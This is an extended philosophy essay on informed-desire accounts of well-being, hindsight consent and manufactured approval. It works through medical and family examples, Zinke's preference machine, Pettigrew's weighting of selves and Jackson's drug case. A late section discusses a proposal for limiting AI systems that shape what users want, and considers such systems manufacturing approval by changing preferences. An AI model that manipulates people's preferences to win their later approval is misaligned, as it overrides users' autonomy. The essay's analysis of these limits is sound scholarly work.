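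So Velleman's objection succeeds against Brandt, who needed the facts alone to determine which desires are rational. The objection matters less in practice, because a doctor with a conscious patient can describe the risk both ways. If the patient gives the same answer each time, the doctor has some reason to think the wording didn't produce it.

### An advisor with a different character

Even if a fully informed version of a person could exist, the actual person might not care what that version thinks. Rosati (1995) groups the theories of Rawls, Brandt and Railton as "Ideal Advisor" accounts. She objects that nothing can be good for someone who is incapable of caring about it, and that full information may give the advisor concerns the actual person lacks.

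Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with her friends to understand how they feel. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care about the advisor's wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want it.

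Railton's account can handle the pie case, because his advisor says what she wants for the actual person, whose tastes she knows. But she still decides what to recommend by her own standards, and learning so much may have changed them. According to Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the intuition behind desire-based theories is that we shouldn't judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. Raibley (2010), in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*, reports the worry that the informed counterpart may differ too much from the actual person to be a reliable guide to her good. The tactless woman could object that her highly empathetic counterpart is, in Rosati's phrase, "not really her".

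That protest isn't decisive, since people sensibly take advice from others, such as doctors and friends. Rosati grants that the advisor needn't be the same person in the ordinary sense. The advisor's advice can have authority as long as her standpoint addresses the concerns that made the actual person look for a better-informed view. But Rosati still worries that a process that changes someone so thoroughly could also give her repugnant traits.

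She also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly answer questions about what kind of person to be. Someone may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are among her motives. This reply helps only if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, because then one of her motives already supports the advisor's advice.

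Rosati's other main argument resembles Sobel's. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas choosing licorice ice cream over peach doesn't change a person's tastes. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to be so adaptable that she had no character of her own from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that she is impossible.

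Norlin's more important point is that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that appeal to full information. A theory could instead appeal to what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. He thinks Rosati might accept this, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

This seems the right solution, but an advisor who can't feel more than the tactless woman can may fail to see what the woman is missing. Making the advisor more like the actual person makes the advisor's authority easier for that person to accept, but it also leaves the advisor with less to teach.

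### Motives that information happens to produce

Loeb thinks this tension runs through every full-information theory. These theories draw on the ideas that a person's good should be able to move her and that people judge better when they know more. He argues that no single theory can adequately accommodate both.

Loeb objects to limiting the advisor to what science had discovered in the person's own day, because this makes people's good depend implausibly on when they lived. Under this limit, a surgical patient in 1830 would have had no informed wish for the surgeon to wash his hands, though washing them might have saved her life.

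Even accurate information may produce motives that no one has reason to act on. A patient who needs her appendix out might learn in vivid detail what surgeons do inside an abdomen, and be so revolted that she no longer wants the operation. What she learned is true, but it doesn't make refusing a better idea.

Egonsson (2006) questions why we should leave a person's actual preference unsatisfied because she wouldn't have it in a situation she isn't in. He also asks what we should do with the preferences we discard. The appendix patient still wants to live and, before the surgery lesson, wanted the operation. It would be strange to let her die because a version of her who had sat through the lesson would refuse it.

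A defender can answer that information should change the verdict only when it bears on something the person cares about. On this view, the lesson shouldn't count, because she learned nothing from it about her chances of recovery. The rule is sensible, but it gives priority to the aims a person already has. It supports telling Ahmed how long his journey takes, because he wants to catch the train, but it gives much less support to a procedure that replaces his aims with new ones.

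### Why an improved want should count for more

David Enoch raised a more general objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Subjectivists think a person's attitudes make things good for her, but most count only the attitudes she would have if she were better informed, and Enoch asks why.

He compares this to checking the time on a watch. Someone who wants the right time has good reason to make sure the battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a working watch is more likely to match it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no such reason to charge the battery. Similarly, if milk is good for Lonnie because he wants it, it is unclear why a better-informed Lonnie should overrule him. If milk is bad for him whatever he wants, it makes sense to consult the informed Lonnie, who is more likely to notice.

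Sobel sets out the three other answers that Enoch considers. Subjectivists could say that improved attitudes give more believable results. Enoch replies that many possible theories would give those results, so theirs needs something more in its favour. They could also point out that people look for more information when they are unsure what is good for them. Enoch thinks people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there is an independent truth to discover. Finally, subjectivists could say that our ordinary idea of value is confused and that informed desire is a good replacement. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't threaten this answer, and Sobel observes that many leading subjectivists, including Brandt and Railton, offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

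Sobel also offers his own answer, using the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be miserable together. She wants the marriage she imagines, and in that sense doesn't really want the one she would get. With more information, her desire would be about the actual marriage. The independent fact she would learn is what the marriage would be like, not how good it would be for her.

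Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They needn't believe that one flavour is the correct favourite regardless of what she likes, and they can run the test double-blind so that nobody steers her towards a particular flavour. Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the results they wanted, since it is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

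Enoch also believes that a person's good will be alien to her unless it depends on her actual desires. Sobel replies that a visitor to a town doesn't feel estranged from the restaurants that locals recommend, even though she doesn't yet want to eat at them. People do feel estranged from some of their actual desires, so counting every actual desire would be a poor way to avoid alienation.

Subjectivists have another option, which Sobel credits to Donald Hubin. They can count only what a person actually wants for its own sake, and treat her disappointment when she gets something as a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. This avoids hypothetical desires, but Enoch demands a reason for counting some actual desires and not others.

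Sobel's answer is convincing as a reason to correct people's beliefs about what they are choosing. It also fits the endorsement test. If a patient agrees to "the drip" thinking it is a kind of plaster, her doctor can't claim that she approved of a needle in her vein.

But his answer doesn't justify every condition philosophers have placed on the informed person. A woman can panic about needles while picturing the drip accurately, so his answer gives no reason to ask her again when she is calm. It also doesn't justify giving her a month to reflect or removing the desires she dislikes.

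It is also in tension with Sobel's 1994 article, which argued that nobody could have a perfect forecast of all her possible lives. He later concedes that an idealisation loses this rationale to the extent that it can't guarantee a perfect forecast. The two positions are easiest to combine if a good forecast of a few options is enough.

### Who chooses the procedure

If accuracy doesn't settle how long the patient should reflect or in what mood, somebody has to decide. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, shows why this is harder for people than for Clippy, the imaginary paperclip maximiser. Clippy's programmers might have written its goal in one place in its software. They could then make Clippy cleverer and check that the goal was still the same. But they wouldn't need to ask what an idealised Clippy wanted, because they could read the goal directly. Idealisation is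 supposed to turn a person's tangle of wants, habits and principles into coherent values, so we can't test it by checking whether it left those values unchanged.

We can at least vary the procedure and see whether the answer changes. If the patient would refuse a long course of treatment whether she thought about it for an hour or a month, and whichever fact she heard first, the refusal probably reflects her own preferences. If she would accept it only after Brandt's therapy, as in the example of the ten-day drip, her acceptance is largely due to the therapy. We can also put different people through the same procedure. If they all came out loving cheesecake, we would suspect that the procedure had caused it, though they might all have had an undiscovered love of cheesecake.

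Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with so much information that he needs a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world of light bouncing off tiny, mirror-like machines. He admits that he can't explain the appeal to the actual Carlsmith, but warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

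In his next example, an altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live, but she now considers it brainwashing. Her fully informed self would presumably have read it and become an egoist.

We can't reliably identify suspect persuasion by asking whether it would have worked whatever its content. That description fits an orator who can convince anyone of anything, but it also fits the way people become attached to whichever town they happen to grow up in, which we don't usually call brainwashing. The test also misses the novel, which converts people because of what is in it.

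Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that full information is a neutral standard, since someone who has it isn't missing any facts, but thinks it leaves too much undecided. A person could know all the facts and still not know which of two conflicting desires should give way, how to weigh simple principles against strong intuitions, or why they should decide when calm rather than emotional.

The natural next step is to let the person choose. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that the usual requirements, such as full information and time to think, are themselves preferences about one's preferences (meta-preferences). Some people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. A doctor who insisted on consulting a calm version of such a patient would be applying his own idea of good judgement.

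Suppose the patient's dread of needles has strength 9, and her wish not to be afraid of them has strength 2. If the doctor consults a fearless version of her because of that wish, he lets the weaker preference override the stronger one. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference, and Carlsmith also sees no obvious reason why it should take priority. The doctor could weigh the two against each other, but then the patient's preferences about reflection would no longer be the only basis for choosing the procedure for reflection.

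She may also be undecided about how to reflect. Telling her to choose by the best method is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best system. Or she may clearly prefer a method that seems mistaken. Some people would choose one that locked in their present beliefs and kept out unwelcome facts.

If we say that such people would choose differently if they knew more, we need a procedure for improving them before they choose a procedure, and this starts a regress. We can't stop it by requiring only that a person approves of the procedure after going through it, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could well be grateful for the brainwashing.

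Any fixed stopping point seems arbitrary too. Carlsmith considers ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, taking a step only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

The regress is a serious problem if the last answer is supposed to define what is good for someone. It matters less if she only wants better advice than she can give herself now. She can stop when more checking seems unlikely to make a difference, and rely on whatever her possible informed selves agree about. Carlsmith suspects, for example, that none of his plausible informed selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Her preferences about how to reflect can rule out some procedures and favour others, but they are unlikely to pick out just one.

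Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to listen to, and that this partly means deciding who to be. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks his friend could simply reject that self, even if every procedure for idealising him led to it.

This works for someone who is awake and able to choose. The unconscious patient can't decide which informed version of herself to heed, so her doctor or relatives must decide for her. They can go by what she used to say about how she liked to make decisions, but if that doesn't settle the question, they have to supply part of the answer themselves.

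### One act and a few facts

In the earlier example, the drip reduced the patient's risk of dying from 40% to 10%. The doctor wants to know whether she would accept it if she knew that and knew what the needle would feel like. To consider this, he doesn't need to imagine a version of her with a vastly greater mind.

Sobel's problem largely disappears. She doesn't have to live both lives to answer, because if she survives, her life will be much the same as before. But the problem comes back if a single act decides between very different lives. If only an operation that left her paralysed could save her, she would have to compare the life she knows with one she has never experienced.

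Rosati's objection is also much weaker here. Someone who has learned three facts has nearly the same character as before. If that small change took away her authority, informed consent would be worthless, since a patient who has listened to a surgeon for ten minutes is also a slightly better-informed version of the person who walked in. Loeb's worry is weaker too, because the facts about her chances bear directly on her existing wish to live and so are unlikely to produce a new motive by accident.

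The order in which she learns things might still matter. Researchers could test this for three facts by trying each of the six possible orders on a group of similar patients. But ten facts have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to test, and a life history has far more.

Velleman's objection is no weaker when there are only three facts, and it may be stronger, because the wording of each one matters more. Someone also has to choose the three, usually the doctor in an emergency. He should include whatever could change the patient's answer, but to do that he must already know a good deal about her. A violinist would want to hear about a small risk to the nerves in her hand that another patient might ignore.

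Enoch's question remains too, since it applies to any improvement, however small. But it is easier to answer when the doctor corrects a false belief about how to stay alive, because he relies on the patient's actual wish to live and doesn't have to claim that an improved wish has more authority. He would have to claim this if he consulted a calmer or braver version of her.

A preference utilitarian can ask small questions as well. To decide whether to give the drip, he needs to compare only two outcomes, which may be identical in most respects. He can tell the patient the same three facts and ask how strongly she prefers one outcome to the other. So these advantages come from asking a small question and don't by themselves favour the endorsement test.

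The utilitarian's question tends to broaden, however, because the further a decision's effects reach, the closer he comes to comparing whole worlds. Someone applying the endorsement test can keep the question narrow by asking only about the drip, but the patient can't endorse what she hasn't heard about. If the antibiotic carries a risk of deafness and the doctor doesn't mention it, even a confident yes from her informed self is not approval of what he is about to do.

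## Approval that comes after the person has changed

The doctor could give the patient the drip and ask her once she recovers, instead of guessing what a better-informed patient would say. The answer would then come from the actual patient, who would know what the needle felt like and what the drip did for her. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin quotes a passage where Mill gives a reason to trust her. Mill presumes that people judge their own interests well from personal experience, but not when they decide irrevocably now what will suit them in the distant future.

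A patient's approval of a treatment in hindsight counts for less if the treatment changed what she wants. If a surgeon could make every patient love surgery, none of them would complain, whether or not the operation had been good for them.

### Consent after the fact

Dworkin defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's own good. He starts with parents, who may restrict their children, and sometimes have a duty to, because children can't yet judge all their interests and some mistakes would harm them permanently. But he limits this power by treating it as a bet that the child will eventually see her parents were right. He calls this "future-oriented consent", which concerns what the child will come to welcome, whatever she welcomes now.

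Future-oriented consent limits a power that parents already have for other reasons. If a seventeen-year-old girl can judge the risks of rock climbing as well as her father can, he isn't entitled to forbid it just because he is confident that she will thank him one day.

Dworkin doesn't extend the idea to adults. He asks what fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a kind of insurance, and rejects theories on which interfering with an adult merely carries out his "real will". He appeals to hindsight only when discussing a driver who knows the risks but thinks fastening a seat belt is too much bother. Dworkin considers this irrational, partly because the driver would admit after a serious injury that the bother hadn't been so bad. But he notes that this is a prediction about how the driver will evaluate the consequences, not about what they will be, and that people are more reluctant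 to accept interference based on predictions of that kind.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, went further by basing a general justification of paternalism on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reproduces her conditions. The person must explicitly consent beforehand or afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or told some relevant fact. The last option still allows hypothetical consent, since a person who never learns the fact never actually consents. Carter also discusses brainwashing, which Van De Veer connects with a further condition in her account, so she evidently didn't mean to accept later consent however it came about.

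In the 1970s the psychiatrist Alan Stone proposed a "Thank You Theory" of civil commitment, the practice of detaining mentally ill people for treatment. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process* says the theory rests on an assumption about patients who are temporarily unable to make life-sustaining choices. Stone asked whether a reasonable person with the patient's illness would give up some freedom, in that particular hospital, for treatment with known results in similar cases. Despite the theory's name, this test does not depend on the patient's later thanks. Stone also required a serious and reliably diagnosed illness, and a refusal that the patient was not competent to make. His theory therefore doesn't justify committing a competent patient who refuses treatment, even if she would later have been grateful, or detaining people without treating them.

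Dworkin and Stone require some incapacity at the time of the act, and only Carter treats later consent as the main justification. Mill's example of an unsafe bridge helps decide between these views. An officer sees a man about to step onto the bridge, has no time to warn him, and pulls him back. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks the man's later consent explains why the officer may do this. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* instead explains it by the man's ignorance of the danger.

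If the man is so proud that he never forgives anyone for grabbing him, the officer still seems right to pull him back. If the man instead knows the bridge is unsafe and has decided to risk it, the officer's case is much weaker, even if the man would be thankful later. The man's ignorance therefore seems to explain more than his later consent does, and his thanks are mainly evidence that the officer judged the situation correctly.

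### Gratitude, timing and changes of mind

People can be glad that something happened without accepting what was done to them. Chwang describes a prankster who throws someone's bag into a river. Neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. The owner is glad to have avoided the scorpion but can still demand payment for her ruined belongings. In a similar example from Van De Veer, a gang knocks out a traveller, who then misses a plane that explodes. She prefers what happened to the alternative, partly because she now knows how a gamble turned out, but she may still want the gang prosecuted.

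Chwang therefore defines a person as consenting to an act when she doesn't mind it enough to keep her claim to compensation. She can consent without wanting the act, as when someone agrees to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while preferring her own. On this definition, the traveller doesn't consent. Anyone using hindsight in the endorsement test has to choose between asking "Are you glad it happened?" and "Do you accept that they did it?", because the gang passes only on the first question.

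Van De Veer also objects that lightning might strike someone before she can consent, which would make the permissibility of an act depend on chance. Chwang replies that the same is true of consent given in advance. For example, a patient might refuse surgery, but a malicious person might convince the surgeon that she agreed. Bad luck can defeat either kind of consent if actual facts determine what is permissible, but neither kind if reasonable expectations do. Chwang compares a person who relies on later consent to a bank that lends money because it expects repayment. He concedes that later consent may often be harder to predict.

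Tziporah Kasachkoff asks what to do about someone who is grateful at first, then regrets the act after another change of values. Chwang answers that people also change their minds before an act, and that their latest opinion isn't always the best. For example, someone may refuse while sober and agree the next day while drunk. The philosopher Joel Feinberg would go by the decision the person made most voluntarily. Chwang tests this rule with a creature that has only five lucid minutes in its life. It usually likes wearing its red hat, but during those minutes it finds the hat demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang doesn't know whether others should obey that order.

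For some acts, later approval counts for little against a refusal at the time. Chwang accepts this about sex. Sun (2025) argues in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* that people can always withdraw consent to the use of their bodies, because that consent exists partly to protect their bodily integrity. If so, when a competent patient tells a doctor to take a needle out, the doctor cannot justify leaving it in by saying that the patient will be happy about it next month.

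### Acts that produce their own approval

Someone injected with Parfit's addictive drug may want every dose and still resent the injection, so satisfying his wants does not guarantee his approval. But a chemist could add an ingredient that makes users glad they were injected. Their approval would then be manufactured, because it would exist only because the injection had changed what they want.

The change can look benign. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, adapts an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would end these attachments and leave him wanting only to read about science, which he would do happily for the rest of his life. He would have no false beliefs, his lifetime satisfaction would be higher, and he wouldn't want to change back afterwards. But he doesn't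 want to take the pill. Rawls had objected that theories favouring such exchanges treat people as "bare persons", ready to give up any loyalty for more overall satisfaction.

Zinke's preference adjustment machine is an extreme case of this. The machine deletes every preference that isn't satisfied and creates the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone connected to the machine longs for it to be even. In hindsight, they would also all approve of having been connected, since that is now one of the facts.

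The machine is just as much a problem for preference utilitarianism. Suppose a woman has ten wishes of strength 5, and six of them come true, for a total of 30. The machine deletes the other four and gives her a thousand satisfied wishes of strength 10, bringing her total to 10,030. Subtracting 20 for the four deleted wishes would still leave 10,010. By this measure, we should connect ourselves and everyone else to it.

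A preference utilitarian could avoid this by counting only the preferences people already have. Zinke considers this too strict. Her example is Ann, a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that no lessons could improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting. Years later, Ann wants a honeymoon in the mountains and her husband Ben wants one by the sea. They can afford only one trip and insist on going together, so they can both get what they want only if one of their preferences changes.

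Zinke argues that meta-preferences, which Zinke calls higher-order preferences, don't rule out the machine. Ann may want nobody to tamper with her wish to be a pop star, but the machine can remove that higher-order preference first and then change the wish. If another preference protects the higher-order one, the machine starts further up, and if there is no top level, it changes them all at once. Ann might also have a preference that this very preference never change. Removing it would frustrate it, but the thousands of new satisfied preferences would outweigh that one frustrated preference.

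A utilitarian who counts past preferences could object that Ann's wish to be left alone was still frustrated, even though she no longer has it. That is true, but he also has to weigh that frustration against everything the machine adds.

Zinke suggests adding a "Preference Principle", under which we satisfy people's existing preferences first and change them only when we can't satisfy them. This gives a sensible result in Ann's case and keeps everyone off the machine. But she doubts that a purely preference-based theory can justify it. If only satisfaction matters, a satisfied new wish of strength 5 is worth exactly as much as a satisfied old one. The obvious reasons to put the old wish first are that people should be autonomous, remain themselves, or shape their own preferences, and these are values separate from satisfaction. Zinke fears that most variants, such as allowing only deliberate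 changes or only those a person endorses on reflection, would have the same problem.

Preference utilitarians do have practical reasons for caution. According to the forum post, violating people's consent undermines trust and cooperation. But this is a weak argument against connecting everyone to the machine, because nobody would object afterwards.

### Three versions of Ruth

Suppose Ruth is now eighteen and her uncle can either pay for her to study at a music college or find her a job in a bank. She will take whichever he arranges. She much prefers the college, but working in the bank would change her tastes. The numbers below are the ratings each version of her would give the two lives, assuming the ratings can be put on one scale.

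| | College | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth now | 8 | 3 |
| Ruth after the college | 8 | 4 |
| Ruth after the bank | 2 | 10 |

If her uncle pays for the college, she will approve of his choice by 8 to 4. If he sends her to the bank, she will approve by 10 to 2. Either way, he can truthfully say "You'll thank me for this", so he can't decide what to do from her future thanks alone.

If he compared how grateful Ruth would be, he would choose the bank, since she would rate her life at 10 as a banker and at 8 as a musician. But this comparison favors whichever act does the most to make her approve of it. If the job included a session in Zinke's machine, she would rate the bank even higher.

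A preference utilitarian who goes by the preferences Ruth would have while living each life also chooses the bank. He can say that she would have a more satisfying life there, which is a reasonable thing to tell a young person who has only imagined one future. It is less persuasive if she fully understands how happy the bank would make her and still doesn't want to become that person.

### Harman's argument about being glad

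Elizabeth Harman's 2009 article on "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning raises a problem that arises even without manipulation. We often use this reasoning well, as when someone who doesn't feel like finishing a piece of work tonight reasons that she'll be glad tomorrow if she does. But Harman argues that such a thought can be true, and the later gladness reasonable, without giving the person a reason to act.

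One of her cases concerns parents deciding whether a deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. They expect that if he grows up deaf, they will love him as he is and be glad that they didn't change him. They may well be right. But if hearing would make his life better, their later gladness gives them no reason to refuse the implant, because it comes from their attachment to the son they will actually have rather than from a judgement that he was better off without one.

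The son may feel the same way when he grows up. His friendships, his language and much of his character may have developed as they did because he is deaf, so he can reasonably prefer his actual life to an unfamiliar one that would have gone better. Harman also discusses a teenage girl who has a baby when she had good reason to wait. She comes to love her child, and wishing she had waited would mean wishing for a different child instead.

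In each case the later person may be well informed and thinking clearly. This makes Harman's argument harder to answer than an example about drugs, since we can't dismiss the gladness as a distortion. Someone can reasonably be attached to what she has, but the attachment can't count in favour of getting it, because it doesn't exist until she has it.

Hindsight can still be useful under her argument. The person who finishes her work will be glad because it is done, which was already a reason to do it. If Ruth would rate the bank highly because the work absorbs her, her uncle learns something about how well that life would go. He learns much less if the main reason is that she would have married a colleague and couldn't bear to imagine life without him, since she would probably have loved somebody at the music college too.

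A utilitarian who measures welfare by pleasure can accept all this, since he counts how happy each life would be and gives no extra credit for being glad about the past. A preference utilitarian has more trouble, because the parents will later have a strong preference that their son be just as he is, and if he is deaf, that preference will be satisfied. He needs a reason to leave such preferences out of the total. He can reply that the parents would be equally attached to a son with an implant, so the two attachments cancel out. But if deafness happened to produce stronger attachments, his total would count that in favour of deafness.

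### What the uncle could ask instead

Several rules might stop an act from justifying itself. The uncle would get these results from some of them.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ruth would approve after the act | Both pass |
| Ruth approves now and would approve after the act | Only the college passes |
| Both later Ruths prefer it | Neither passes |
| Highest total from all three Ruths | College, 18 to 17 |
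| Only preferences that exist whatever he does | College, 8 to 3 |

Requiring approval both before and after blocks Arneson's pill, and it blocks Zinke's machine for anyone who objects to it now. It also gives a person's present self a veto. A child who hates school could refuse an education she would later value, and Stone's patients could refuse all treatment, even though hindsight was supposed to help in such cases. One could suspend the veto for people who can't yet judge, as Dworkin does with children, but somebody has to decide who they are. The requirement also can't be applied to a baby, who has no earlier view to consult.

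The forum post favours what it calls preference-affecting views, which value satisfying preferences but not creating satisfied ones. Some versions count only the preferences that exist now, while others count only those that would exist whatever we do, including future ones. The second kind helps to explain why expected later approval can sometimes count in favour of an act. A girl who hates the dentist will want good teeth when she is thirty, whether or not her parents take her now, so her later approval won't depend on a want that the visit created. The man who takes Arneson's pill will approve only because of wants that the pill gave him. Without the pill, those wants would never exist, so they couldn't be frustrated.

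Counting only the preferences people already had seems the most useful way of identifying manufactured approval. The patient who thanks her doctor for the drip does so because she already wanted to live before he treated her. But the rule assigns no value in itself to creating a preference and then satisfying it, which is one of the best things people do for each other, as when a father teaches his daughter to love music. The rule still permits him to teach her if it pleases her now or nobody minds. The forum post mentions a compromise, which would count new preferences if the gain were large enough, but rejects it for imposing too much on people. The compromise would also allow Zinke's machine, which can always produce a larger gain.

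A stricter rule requires approval from each self that would result from the available options. This removes the advantage of whichever act the uncle chooses, because Ruth the musician gets a say about the bank and Ruth the banker gets a say about the college. Here they disagree, so the rule gives no answer. Adding the ratings of all three Ruths does give an answer, but only by a single point, and it counts at least one person who will never exist. The uncle could also abuse this method by considering a third option, such as a more thorough training programme whose graduates would love banking, to raise the bank's total.

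Another approach is to consider how the later approval came about. Chwang says that brainwashing produces consent by skipping a person's reasoning, whereas the man at the unsafe bridge still has to make up his own mind about the officer. Franklin and colleagues similarly discuss "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how one's preferences form. They cite an account on which it is wrong to change people's preferences subliminally, because people then can't understand why they have the preferences they do. That account rules out induced addiction but allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character.

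This handles the machine, the drug and the pill, but not Carlsmith's novel that turns its readers into egoists, since they reason their way through it. It may also exclude too much. Medication for a psychotic illness doesn't work by giving the patient reasons, yet her later thanks seem to count for something. One could answer that the medication restores her ability to reason, but then what matters is how well she can reason afterwards, and someone who has been through Zinke's machine might reason perfectly well.

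Children are a harder case. Chwang observes that cult members and ordinary parents both instil the values that later lead their children to approve of how they were raised, often before the children have any opinion to override. He thinks the two cases differ in how the approval was caused, but leaves open what makes one causal history acceptable and another not.

If Ruth changes through years of ordinary work and conversation at the bank, nothing has bypassed her reasoning. Both options then pass, so her uncle still has to choose between them.

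### Giving each self a weight

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats the choice as a problem of combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves. Each self's values get a weight, and the best option is the one with the highest weighted total. Let w be the weight of Ruth's present self, and 1 − w the weight of the self she would become under the option she chooses.

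College: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Bank: 3w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 7w

The weighting favours the college whenever w is more than 2/7 (about 29%). If each year of her life had the same weight and her tastes changed after one year, it would favour the bank if she spent more than two and a half years there with her new tastes. So if her uncle weights every year equally, he will usually decide in favour of her later tastes, simply because she would have them for longer.

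The wishes of past selves can also get some weight. If Ruth practised the violin for three hours a day as a child because she dreamed of becoming a musician, she may feel that she owes her younger self something. But few people would let the wish they had at six to be an astronaut decide their career.

Weighting improves on requiring approval both before and after because no self has a veto. It also makes the disagreement about weights precise, since anyone who recommends the bank must give Ruth's present values less than 2/7 of the total. But it doesn't fully solve the problem of manufactured approval, because as long as future selves have some weight, an act can make them enthusiastic enough to outweigh the present self. With w at one half, the bank would win if Ruth the banker rated it above 13. A fixed upper limit on ratings would prevent this, but it would also limit how much a real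 improvement in her life could count.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Pettigrew is mainly concerned with people making decisions about their own lives, who can reasonably choose some of the weights themselves. Ruth's uncle has less right to choose them for her. If he asks her, she may give her present self most of the weight, whereas Ruth the banker would probably have told him to think of the future.

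### Judging a life from its final preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a form of hindsight approval as one limit on AI systems that affect what their users want. They consider a whole course of events, including what happens to a person's preferences and beliefs along the way, and judge it by the preferences she has at the end. Their condition is

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

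Here τ is the course of events, θ_T is the person's preferences at the final time T, and D is how dissatisfied she is with τ at that time. D is high if she would have preferred τ to be changed in some readily available way. The condition allows τ only if D is below a chosen tolerance, ε.

On its own, this has the same problem as the uncle's promise that Ruth will thank him. If the college and the bank are the only options, D is zero for both, because each later Ruth prefers the life she got. Zinke's machine also scores zero. The result can also depend on T, since someone might be delighted after a year and regretful after ten. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition depends on the time of evaluation, and mention judging over a longer period as an alternative.

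They don't rely on final preferences alone. The system is supposed to improve a person's well-being, which they take to include objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and four other requirements limit how it may do this. Most of these do little to prevent manufactured approval. One limits conflict between short-term wants and long-term values, but a person who wants everything to be as it is may have no such conflict. Another forbids increasing factual errors that affect people's preferences, but Zinke's machine can work without deceiving anyone. A third requires the system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want, but the machine's operators could be quite sure.

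The remaining requirement, bounded influence, is more effective. It limits how far, and how fast, a person's expected preferences under the system may diverge from those she would have had under some baseline. Suppose we measure the distance between two versions of Ruth by adding up the differences in their ratings, and set the limit at 5. If the baseline is Ruth as she is now, the college moves her by 1 and the bank moves her by 6 + 7 = 13, so only the college passes.

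The result depends on the baseline. If everyone from Ruth's school normally goes to work in the bank, the baseline might be Ruth the banker. Sending her there then counts as no influence, while paying for the college moves her by 6 + 6 = 12 and breaks the limit. The formula also compares average preferences, so a system that tossed a coin to decide whether to make her love or hate banking could leave her average unchanged and pass, even though it was certain to change her drastically.

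Kanwal and Tran also discuss a test by Carroll and colleagues, which accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences under consideration. This resembles asking each of the selves that the options would produce. Doing nothing always passes, because it is never worse than itself. In Ruth's case, the test rejects whichever of the college and the bank she would go to only if her uncle interfered. Kanwal and Tran object that the test would often recommend inaction in practice.

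They recognise that their own limit has a similar weakness. A baseline of no intervention helps prevent manipulation, but it is a poor standard for someone whose preferences are already being shaped by addiction or discrimination, because leaving her alone may harm her more than changing her would. They allow other baselines, such as what a human tutor would have done, and accept that choosing one involves deciding which changes in a person count as improvements.

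## Approval under risk and among people who disagree

Ruth's opinion of the bank changed because her tastes changed. People whose tastes stay the same can also change their minds about an act when they learn how a gamble turned out. Like the traveller who missed the plane that exploded, they can be glad of the result without approving of the decision.

### A decision and its result

The philosopher Frank Jackson invented a medical case that shows how much it matters which of the two one judges. Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose John rates a complete cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at 0.

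| | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Once all the facts are known, drug A will never be the best choice. So if Jill picks the act most likely to look best in hindsight, she must choose B or C, and either has a 50% chance of killing John. If she maximises the expected hindsight rating, she gives him A, which has an expected rating of 90, compared with 50 for B or C. The doctor who withheld the drip because most informed patients would refuse it made a mistake similar to choosing B or C, but the drip, unlike A, was the best treatment for some patients.

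Counting regrets would mislead Jill in the same way. With A, John is certain to regret missing the cure, while with B there is an even chance that nobody will regret anything. She also has to consider how large the regret would be. John ends up 10 short of the best result with A and 50 short on average with B.

Jill could also ask herself whether John would accept her decision, given what she knew. He can accept A even after learning that B would have cured him. If she gave him B and it worked, he could be delighted and still report her to the medical board. Hindsight is useful here mainly for correcting the ratings, for example if John finds that living with the remaining rash is worth 70 to him and not 90. Finding out that B was the cure doesn't show whether Jill chose sensibly.

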